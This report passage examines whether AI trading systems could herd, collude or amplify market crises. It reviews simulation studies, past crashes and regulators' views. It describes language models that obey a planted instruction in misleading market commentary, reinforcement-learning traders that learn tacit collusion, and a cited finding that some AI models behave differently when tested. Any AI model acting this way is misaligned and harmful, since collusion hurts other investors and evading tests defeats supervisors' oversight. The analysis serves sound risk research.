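(K/2) × [e^(−2(A − K)/K) − e^(−2(D − K)/K)] / (D − A)

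with a minimum of 1.6 cents. Consider a $100m tranche that bears losses between 8% and 12% of the pool. With no late payments, K is 0.04 and the bank needs about $5.9m of capital. If 5% of the loans fall seriously behind, K rises to 0.063 and the requirement to about $33m. At about 17%, the bank needs a dollar of capital for every dollar it holds.

This formula uses current data on the loans, which a rating agency might be slow to reflect. But it is still a shared model, which regulators adopted after Congress removed credit ratings from this rule. All banks that use it face a higher requirement when the same loans go bad, much as they once did after a downgrade. Under the 2001 rule, a cut from BBB to BB doubled the capital for a tranche. Here, a rise in serious delinquencies from zero to 5% of the loans multiplies it by more than five.

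State insurance regulators made a similar exchange. Starting in 2009, they stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities and hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate losses on each security. In a 2022 paper, Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds. This is good evidence that rating-based rules had been forcing sales. The reform also greatly reduced the capital insurers had to hold against these securities, so it made forced selling rarer partly by letting insurers take more risk.

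Other countries went less far than the US. In 2013 the EU told banks, insurers and funds to make their own credit assessments and not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings, but it still uses ratings in its capital rules, as the Basel standards allow. The US approach is harder to apply to small institutions, which may lack the staff to analyse every bond.

Even in the United States, private investment mandates and loan contracts continued to rely on credit ratings, because section 939A covers only federal rules. A bond's downgrade can therefore still force a fund to sell it. The Federal Reserve also used agency ratings to decide which companies qualified for the corporate bond-buying programme it set up in March 2020.

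The issuer-pays arrangement also survived. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign an agency to each new structured security, so that banks could no longer choose the agency most likely to give a high rating. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never adopted the system. It did tighten the rules that separate an agency's analysts from its sales staff. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for about 95% of the ratings outstanding in the United States, including many ratings of government bonds.

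## Experiments on whether AI traders act alike

If many firms let AI make their trading decisions, the systems might buy and sell together even if no rule required it. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets where AI traders decide for themselves whether to buy, sell or redeem. Some of these traders learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which read a description of the market and reason about what to do. Traders of each kind acted alike under some conditions and differently under others. For language models, changing the instructions or information they received could change whether they acted alike.

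### Routes to similar behaviour

Two firms that use the same language model may get the same advice from it, much as investors in 2007 got the same ratings from Moody's. The advice could also differ, because language models choose their words partly at random and firms write their own instructions, called prompts. Firms that also share a prompt are more likely to get the same advice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the traders' actions.

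Models from different companies can resemble one another because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Similarly, the quantitative funds of 2007 built their models separately but found the same shares because they searched the same price histories.

A shared objective can have the same effect. Trading firms reward their systems for profit, and developers train language models to give answers that people like. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that training language models this way may push capable ones towards similar responses, but they did not test the idea.

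AI traders can learn from one another's behaviour without any contact between their owners, because each trader's orders move the price and the others learn from that price.

AI traders could act less alike if they used different data. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a conference panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault said that a single online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 data sets. Two funds with the same algorithm could therefore receive different signals, unless they buy the same data. Foucault had not researched whether funds do buy the same data.

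### Errors that language models share

When many traders make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out. Shared errors do not. Ross and colleagues express this as

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² the variance of one trader's error and ρ the average correlation between two traders' errors. Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

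To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left. For a single model, this remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 was common to the group. That implies a ρ of just under 0.5, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel errors only about as well as two independent traders.

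More capable models were more alike. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning explained 58% of the variation in how strongly the two models were correlated. Whether both came from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues doubt that buying from more suppliers would reduce the correlation much.

The evidence for this is limited. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them, and there are too few to rule out a supplier effect. The remainder also includes sensible reactions, so two models that both respond well to a price trend or an analyst's view will look correlated, while a weak model that answers erratically will not. The result may partly reflect capable models reading the same information in the same way.

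Studies that use questions with known answers measure shared errors more directly. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues attributed the agreement to shared architectures, which suggests that a model's origins matter after all. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In the formula above, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7.

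### When every trader reads the same commentary

Correlated trades can still make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were copies of a single language model, which saw a noisy estimate of the value. The rest were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell in proportion to net orders. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model.

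These traders all used the same model, and prices became more accurate. Thurner and colleagues found a similar result with funds that shared a correct valuation and could not borrow.

Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. The more language models there were, the further the price was from the true value. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. When the true value jumped to 120, a model that cut the estimate by 25% got 90, so it sold at 100 when it should have bought. With neutral commentary, all the models' orders pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of orders from Google's Gemini did so, 54% from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from the more capable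 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The commentary also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read. It did not mix different models in one market or include human traders for comparison, and people who read eight unanimous reports might also sell. But it shows that following the same news can matter more than using the same model, since a single model produced both the accurate prices and the badly wrong ones.

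### Following the herd or one's own information

A trader herds when it ignores its own information and copies what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment on finance professionals, this time with language models, to test whether the models herd.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one after another. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the first version, the dealer who sets the price knows that every trader has a signal and adjusts the price fully after each trade. The price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed, so herding is never profitable.

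In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value from 50. The traders with signals know whether one has, but the dealer does not, so the price moves too little and copying earlier trades can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee used four language models, including two versions of Claude. In the first version of the experiment, the models fully followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models never herded, while the professionals herded about 5% of the time. The models differed widely, with Meta's Llama 3 following its signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%.

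In the second version, Hansen and Lee also tried a prompt that guided the models towards the most profitable decision:

| Decision in the second version | Professionals | Language models | Models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal fully | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded when it paid | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herded when it did not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Without the special prompt, the models passed up every chance to profit from herding because they ignored the earlier trades. In one session there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. But if the earlier traders were following their own signals, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3, and each sale or bad signal divides them by 7/3. Four purchases, one sale and a bad signal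 leave odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, so the asset was worth about 84 and the model should have bought. (Hansen and Lee's figure is 83, because a few of the earlier traders may have had no signal.)

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could make markets less prone to herding, depending on how firms instruct it. The profit-maximising prompt almost quadrupled the models' expected payoff, so a trading firm would have a strong reason to use a similar one. Herding also created more opportunities to herd, which arose in 37% of decisions without the prompt and 82% with it. More capable models might take account of earlier trades without being told to.

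The conclusion also assumes that traders have different information. In the experiment, each trader received a separate signal. If many firms bought the same data, AI traders that followed their own information would all trade in the same direction.

In another test, Hansen and Lee showed the models good news in green and bad news in red, and the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colours were swapped, the models followed their signals only 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. They had presumably learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, which could be a source of shared mistakes.

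AI traders may also act on their opinions more readily than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market made up entirely of language models and found that their trades followed their stated expectations more closely than people's do. As a result, AI investors who share a valuation could trade closer together in time than human investors would.

### Runs on a simulated fund

Investors may withdraw money from a sound fund because they expect others to do so. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, used a game with this risk to compare language models with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the game, each investor in a mutual fund either redeems its shares early or stays until the fund's investments mature. Early redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay.

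If the fund's investments are poor enough, everybody should redeem, and if they are good enough, everybody should stay. In between, theory allows two outcomes. Staying is best if the others stay, and redeeming is best if the others redeem. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, the full working paper, ran the game under three conditions:

| Condition | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
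|---|---|---|
| Everybody sees how good the investments are, and there is no risk of default | All redeem below a certain quality and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay when quality is in the middle range |
| The investments may also default | All redeem, even when quality is high | Much the same as without default risk |
| Each investor sees only a slightly inaccurate private signal of quality | Some go on redeeming needlessly | Nearly all redeem below a common cutoff and stay above it |

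The Q-learning investors redeemed too often because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. A Q-learning investor keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and updates it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Suppose that α is 0.2, redeeming always pays 1, and staying pays 1.2 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying is better because it pays 1.08 on average. But if the investor's estimate for staying is 1.1 and the fund then defaults, the estimate drops to 0.88. The investor now redeems, and while it keeps redeeming, it gets no new results from staying that could correct the estimate. Q-learning programs sometimes try the other action at random, but in these experiments they did so too rarely to recover.

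Separate investors learned the same bad lesson from similar losses, and all of them ended up worse off. The language models avoided this mistake because they calculated the average payoff instead of learning it from experience.

Language models had trouble in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others will do. Identical models given the same prompt disagreed about whether the others would stay or redeem. Copies of the same model can therefore make different decisions when the prompt gives no reason to prefer one answer.

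Private signals removed most of this disagreement. An investor with a bad signal could infer that others had probably seen bad signals too, and so had a reason to expect redemptions. Anand and colleagues treat the greater agreement as an improvement because it makes behaviour easier to predict. The agreement also means that if a small decline in the fund's prospects crosses the common cutoff, redemptions can jump from almost none to almost total.

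*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) presents a model in which AI's speed, skill at processing information and reliance on common data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

### Runs that develop over several rounds

Anand and colleagues' language models never redeemed when the fund was clearly sound, but in another experiment language models often caused a bank to fail when it could have survived. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 depositors, all using the same language model in any given run, 12 rounds in which to leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. They tested seven models in five runs each. The bank failed in 77% of all runs, and in every run with four of the models. In a similar game where creditors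 could refuse to renew a loan, the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail. These correspond to the middle range of the fund game, where some language models leave and others stay. In that game, investors decide only once, so the outcome is a mix of the two. When depositors decide repeatedly, the first withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at low prices, and the remaining depositors see a weaker bank in the next round, so a run can develop even if they do not all think alike at the start.

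These failure rates are little guide to how often real banks would fail, because they depend on the chosen settings. The way depositors answered may also have increased withdrawals. Each reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew the decision at random. A depositor who reports only 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in the 12 rounds.

Comparing different rules for the same bank is more informative. The failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Fu and colleagues found that such commitments worked when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. UK pension schemes faced a similar problem in 2022, when each investor in a pooled fund had a reason to wait for the others to pay.

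### Algorithms that learn to collude

AI traders can also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated reinforcement-learning traders with private information about an asset. If each trades heavily on that information, the price soon reveals it and their profits disappear. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and so earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

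They reached this result in two ways. When random trading was light and many other investors traded with little regard for information, the algorithms used the price to keep one another from trading aggressively. Each held back while the price stayed in its usual range, and traded aggressively if an unusual move suggested that another had stopped holding back. In other conditions, they stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky results and did not try it often enough to learn that it was profitable. This error is much like the hot stove effect, except that the traders profited because they all made it.

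Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative and harms other investors. It does not by itself make traders sell together in a crisis, and traders who hold back may have smaller positions to sell. But Dou and colleagues show that removing every link between firms' AI systems would not be enough to keep their behaviour independent.

### Two claims about whole markets

At the Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which AI traders watched the whole market and adapted to it. He said that once these traders made up about 6% of the market, or less, trading quickly became synchronised and the market went through a series of crises. The claim is unpublished, and in the talk Kedrosky did not explain how the traders chose their orders, how prices responded or whether anyone could borrow.

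A small group can destabilise a market, but it usually needs high leverage. Under the assumptions of Adrian and colleagues' example, a group that owns 6% of the market brings the feedback gain g to 1 only if its leverage is about 17. Kedrosky's traders may have affected the market differently, such as by prompting other traders to act. Without the details, the 6% figure is not evidence of where any real threshold lies.

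Kedrosky described another simulation, also without a published paper, that used disguised versions of seven past turning points, including the Great Depression and the global financial crisis. By contrast, the language models in this one underreacted to crises and overreacted to trivial events. Traders like that would be slow to join a crash, though they might all fail to prepare for one.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer a formal model. AI traders share part of their errors, and the prices they move become part of the data from which they learn. The strength of this loop is

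r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ the similarity of their signals, β the strength of the feedback from prices and λ′ the price impact. A shock grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), the same form as the multiplier for g. If β is zero, r is also zero, so shared errors alone make prices more volatile but do not set off a spiral.

Meng and Chen use US investment managers' quarterly reports of their shareholdings to estimate that the loop makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. The average similarity between two large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical.

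The estimate is too weak to rely on. Nobody observed which managers used AI, so Meng and Chen inferred an adoption rate of 70% from the growing similarity of portfolios, which is what AI was supposed to explain. The growth of index funds and of a few very large technology companies could also have made portfolios more alike, although some of their tests adjust for this. They acknowledge that their figure for β mixes feedback with ordinary learning, and their minute-by-minute figures for past crashes come from the model. They call the causal evidence only suggestive.

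A more basic reason to doubt the formula is that price impact is in the denominator, so the loop becomes stronger when orders move prices less. But forced selling did more damage when orders moved prices more, both in the calculation of g and in every episode from 1987 to 2022. Meng and Chen also use the same symbol for market depth and its inverse, so it is hard to tell what their result about depth means.

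### What happens when AI traders borrow

In most of these experiments, the AI traders had no debt and no lender who could demand collateral. The bank in Fu and colleagues' experiment had to sell assets at a discount, but its depositors had not borrowed. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether AI traders would make the same mistake than of whether that mistake would lead to a crash. The simulated assets also had a known true value and prices were set by a fixed rule, whereas real traders change their methods when they lose money.

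Only Hansen and Lee compared AI with human professionals in the same task. Human traders also read the same news and copy one another, so the other experiments cannot show that AI traders act more alike than the people they would replace.

Leverage would change which kinds of similarity matter. In the example used to explain the feedback gain, a 1% fall in prices forced a group of firms to sell $4bn. The firms would have to make those first sales even if they used ten unrelated AI models, because their lenders set the leverage limit.

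It could still affect who buys. Suppose the potential buyers in that example also use AI, read the same alarming commentary as everyone else and bid a little less, so that each $1bn of sales lowers the price by 0.25% instead of 0.2%. Then g rises from 0.8 to 1, and the fall grows without limit instead of stopping at 5%. Testing this would require an experiment with borrowed money and collateral calls, in which buyers share the same AI model and news in some runs but not in others.

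## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The six mechanisms differ in what firms shared, how much they had borrowed and what made them sell. For value-at-risk (VaR) limits, the table uses Japan in 2003, the case where the limits most plausibly caused sales.

| Mechanism | What firms shared | Leverage | What forced the selling | Speed | What ended it | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
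| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | A trading rule | None needed | The rule itself | Five trading days | The Federal Reserve's promise of cash, then company buybacks | AI traders with the same instruction to limit losses |
| Convergence trades, 1998 | Positions | Over 25 at LTCM in January, over 54 by the end of August | Losses, collateral calls and risk limits | About three months | 14 firms took over LTCM and sold its positions slowly | Separate models that find the same price gaps |
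| Quantitative equity funds, 2007 | Positions found in the same data | Commonly 4 to 10 | Probably leverage limits and managers' decisions to cut risk | Three days | The selling stopped and prices recovered | Machine-learning models trained on the same price histories |
| VaR limits, Japan, 2003 | A risk measure | Banks funded largely by deposits | Probably limits on bond desks, and stop-loss rules | About three months | Bank of Japan loans | Risk software that reacts to volatility in the same way |
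| Default models and ratings, 2007–2008 | Assumptions and ratings | 60 on top-rated mortgage securities in 2006 | Downgrades, mandates and collateral calls | Over a year | Rescues such as the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG | A credit model that many lenders buy from one supplier |
| LDI funds, 2022 | A hedge | 1.9 on average, rising to about 2.8 | Collateral calls | Four trading days | Bank of England purchases | No close one, because the loans forced the sales |

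Only portfolio insurance was itself a strategy of selling as prices fell. In the other five cases, the pressure to sell came mainly from lenders, risk limits, investment mandates or managers who feared further losses. They would put the same pressure on a firm whether a person or an AI system chose its investments.

### How trading firms use AI now

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions changed between the two surveys. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

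Some firms had given agents more freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Firms were especially reluctant to let agents execute trades, make payments or approve customers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to do these things, even counting planned deployments.

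These percentages count every firm equally, whatever its size. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones. The feedback gain depends on how many assets change hands together, so two large trading firms with autonomous agents could increase it more than fifty small ones. The published summaries do not identify the two firms.

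On trading, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a similar pattern when it surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* ("Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry") reports that 30% used agents and another 25% were running pilots. The main uses were finding information, drafting documents, writing software and running office processes, along with some trading-related work.

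The figures for agents are a poor guide to the use of machine learning, which already influences many trades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how high-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds moved over several decades from simple statistical methods to decision trees and neural networks. These firms usually build the models themselves and train them on past data to predict prices. Other parts of the trading system then apply risk limits and decide how long to hold a position. In early 2025, firms that used neural networks mostly did so within fixed rules and with a person involved. No single technique was generally better than the others.

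Funds that use machine learning resemble the quantitative funds of 2007. Language-model agents work from text, such as news, company reports and their own instructions, and firms often rent the underlying model from an outside supplier. Firms that rent the same language model are therefore more like the investors who relied on Moody's.

Machine learning also needs a lot of good data, which exists for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives. It is less suited to thinly traded assets like the mortgage CDOs of 2007. Language models can read the documents for such assets, so they could extend shared AI judgements to markets that other machine learning has hardly reached.

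### Whether AI will make traders more alike

Officials who warn about AI trading are mostly worried about the future. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He named herding and closer links between important markets as possible risks (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first was about how firms were using AI and the second was about what agents could do. In November 2026 the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

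The Bank's 2025 paper gives three ways AI traders could end up with similar positions. They could use the same few open-source or third-party models, they could use the same data, or their developers could independently settle on similar designs. If the traders had also borrowed, a shock could force them to sell at the same time. Breeden adds that agents may respond alike to the same prompts or triggers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

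Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that reliance on AI models could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. CNA reported both the speech and a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of its contacts called AI a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is poor evidence about herding, because the contacts were also thinking of cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in AI shares.

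Others expect AI to steady markets or make investors behave less alike. The Bank's 2025 paper notes that AI could help firms manage risk, leaving fewer leveraged investors unprepared for price moves. It also cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, which suggested that fund managers could use AI to tailor investments to each client and so reduce correlations. Some of the experiments are consistent with this view. Hansen and Lee's language models herded less than human professionals did, at least until they were prompted to maximise profit.

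Tailored portfolios would help less if AI managers ran them all by the same rule. A thousand clients could own different shares and still sell on the same day if their managers all cut risk when volatility rises. If better risk management through AI leads firms to borrow less or hold more cash in calm periods, fewer of them will have to sell later. If it only helps them spot trouble sooner, they will sell sooner, and prices will fall for everyone still holding the asset. The British bank that left the UK swap-spread trade early in 1998 may have protected itself, but its sales added to the losses of the firms still in it.

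Officials also disagree about what to do. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests of AI agents would focus on herding. In a June speech, Breeden said that a person could not realistically oversee every action an agent takes. She asked whether markets needed something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which could limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) called the speech her first signal that AI might need its own rules.

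In November, Hall argued that delegating decisions to an agent with different aims is an old problem. He stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules, and did not call for new ones. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told MPs in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI.

A kill switch would work better against a fault in the AI than against forced selling. If a bad software update made many agents sell, stopping them would stop the sales. But a fund that owed its bank cash by the next morning would still have to raise the money, and the switch would also stop any AI traders that were buying.

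### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is strongest for firms that build their own models but train them on the same data to pursue the same goal, as the quantitative funds of 2007 did. A more powerful method could find patterns that older ones missed, which would make portfolios more varied for a while. But if the new patterns are profitable, other funds with the same data and similar tools are likely to find them too.

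The use of AI in lending has a parallel in the mortgage crisis. The Bank's 2025 paper warns that if many firms used the same open-source model components or data libraries, one unnoticed error could make them all misprice credit, a failure it compares to the collective mispricing of risk before 2008. Sellers of loans could also learn to exploit a shared model, much as banks used the rating agencies' software to design CDOs. A broker who submitted thousands of applications could work out which weak borrowers the model approved, and every lender that used the model would then attract the same kinds of bad loans.

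Overlap between AI traders could also be hard to see in calm markets. Suppose two AI traders make unrelated trades on 245 days of a 250-day year and identical trades on the other five, when the market is under stress. If their trades are similar in size all year, the correlation between them is about 5/250, or 0.02. Chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.06 in either direction over 250 days, so nobody could distinguish 0.02 from zero, even though the two traders would sell together on all five days of stress. The correlations between LTCM's trades also looked reassuringly low until 1998.

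Both the models and the people who supervise them have few crises to learn from. According to the Bank's 2025 paper, neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data, such as a sudden change in volatility. A supervisor who has seen a model trade only in calm markets has little basis for predicting how it will behave in a crash.

Reliance on a few suppliers is a third similarity. In the October 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of the most important ones. The three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. Firms also understood outside systems less well. For systems they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside. Firms that use outside systems are in a similar position to investors who bought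 credit ratings because they could not assess the securities themselves.

However, the three suppliers' combined share of 54% does not mean that most firms use the same model. If the three had equal shares, two relationships picked at random would both involve the same one of these suppliers about 10% of the time (3 × 0.18²). If one supplier had almost all of the 54%, the figure would be about 29%. Firms also use these models for many tasks unrelated to trading. But Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies can share errors, so counting suppliers may understate the similarity.

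A supplier's failure could also remove buyers from a market without causing anyone to sell. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on one provider of critical software. If an outage stopped many AI traders while prices were falling, the remaining sellers would find fewer buyers, and each sale would lower prices more. Sellers faced a similar shortage of buyers in August 2007, when market makers probably withdrew.

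Most safeguards for AI apply to one firm at a time, as bank supervision did before earlier crises. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. It expects firms to stress-test their AI, keep fallback options and know whether they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A firm that did all this would still not know how many rivals relied on the same model. The Financial Policy Committee recognised this problem in November 2026, when it said that AI agents could amplify pressure on markets even if each one worked as its owner intended.

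The Bank does have one project, Project Logos, that extends beyond individual firms. It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The aim is to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

### Where the comparison fails

A portfolio insurer's formula fixed how much to sell at each price, so anyone who knew the formula and the amount insured could calculate how much the insurer would sell if prices fell. An AI trader can change its response as it learns, which could help or harm the market. It might stop selling when prices fall far below its estimate of value, much as many insurers in 1987 overrode their formulas. But it might also learn to profit from other firms' forced sales. The Bank's 2025 paper warns that models could learn that market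 stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

In 1987, a portfolio insurer could have published a schedule of its future sales to reassure buyers. The owner of an AI trader that keeps learning could not publish a reliable schedule without fixing the trader's behaviour in advance, which would give up the benefit of letting it adapt.

Two portfolio insurers with the same formula and inputs would have sold the same proportion of their shares, but two copies of a language model may act differently even with the same prompt, as Anand and colleagues found in their simulated fund. Counting the firms that use one model can therefore overstate how similarly they will act. But random differences between copies do not make the market's total selling unpredictable. If 100 AI traders of equal size each have a 60% chance of selling, independently of one another, between 50 and 70 of them will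 sell about 95% of the time. If bad news raises that chance to 90%, about 90 will sell. The danger depends mainly on how much the same news raises every trader's chance of selling, which a test on a single copy could miss.

An AI supplier can also change the behaviour of many firms on the same day by updating its model, even if prices have not moved. The nearest precedent is a mass downgrade, such as Moody's cuts to subprime mortgage securities in July 2007. That downgrade was public, but a firm may not know how an update has changed its model's judgements, or which competitors received it. Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the subjects firms now negotiate in AI contracts. A firm can protect itself by testing each new version before using it, if the supplier allows that. If firms adopted the update at different times, any change in their trading would also be less sudden.

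People could explain the strategies behind the earlier crises, even if outsiders did not know who was following them. LTCM's partners knew why they owned Shell shares and had shorted Royal Dutch. The managers of a fund that uses a neural network may not know why it holds a position. At meetings in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said it was no longer tenable to check a complex model by understanding its inner workings (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the system can do.

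Testing could give supervisors an advantage they lacked in 1998 and 2007. In 1998, they could not have got accurate answers by asking every arbitrage desk what it would do after a Russian default. A supervisor with access to firms' AI traders could run them all through the same simulated crisis and compare their orders, without understanding how any of them worked. The test would need each firm's actual prompts, data and risk limits, because these can change the result. It would also be less reliable if the systems behaved differently when tested, and Breeden cites evidence that some AI models do.

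The most important difference is that AI does not by itself create debt or a collateral call. If a fund has no debt and its investors cannot withdraw their money, a bad decision by its AI trader need not force the fund to sell anything later. AI could still influence how much firms borrow, for example by finding trades that look safe enough to justify more leverage, but the loan would directly cause the forced sale, as it did in 2022.

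Recent events show how much crowding can develop without autonomous AI traders. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that many investors held similar positions based on recent rises in share prices, and that leverage could make a fall in AI-related shares worse. The warning was about investors betting on AI companies, not about trading by AI. In November the Bank reported that leveraged hedge funds were following similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. Market participants told the Bank that funds had helped push up French yields by cutting their positions, although the effect on other markets was limited.

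Bank deposits are an exception, because AI agents could create the demand for cash themselves. Barr warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs, even if they were working properly. Suppose a bank has £100bn of deposits and £15bn of cash. If customers' agents moved 20% of the deposits in an afternoon to get a better interest rate, the bank would have to raise £5bn by borrowing or selling assets. This could happen even if the customers had no debts, because the bank itself is leveraged. The risk is small for now. Breeden says consumers mostly use agents for recommendations, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions restrict automated access to customers' accounts.

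### Shared methods that caused no crisis

The six episodes are a biased sample, because each was chosen because it ended badly. Many firms have shared methods for decades without a similar crisis. Bond investors calculate duration in much the same way, many life insurers use common mortality tables, and index funds that track the same index hold nearly identical portfolios by design. These methods can do harm in some situations, but an error in a mortality table usually emerges over years of claims, and most index funds have no lender who can demand collateral.

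The list cannot show how often a shared method leads to a crisis, because it leaves out the shared methods that didn't lead to one. If firms had widely shared 12 methods since 1980 and six had led to a crisis, the risk would be one in two. If they had shared 600 and six had led to a crisis, it would be one in 100. Nobody has counted these methods, and it would be hard to decide what qualifies as a separate one.

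Even the methods on the list worked without a crisis most of the time. Banks were using VaR widely by 2001, but most rises in volatility since then have not led to anything like the Japanese sell-off of 2003. Traders used the Gaussian copula for years on CDOs of company debt and lost much less on them than on mortgage CDOs. Machine learning may belong in this group, since trading firms have used it widely without a crisis like those in the table. That record is only mildly reassuring, because LTCM's trades also did well for several years before 1998.

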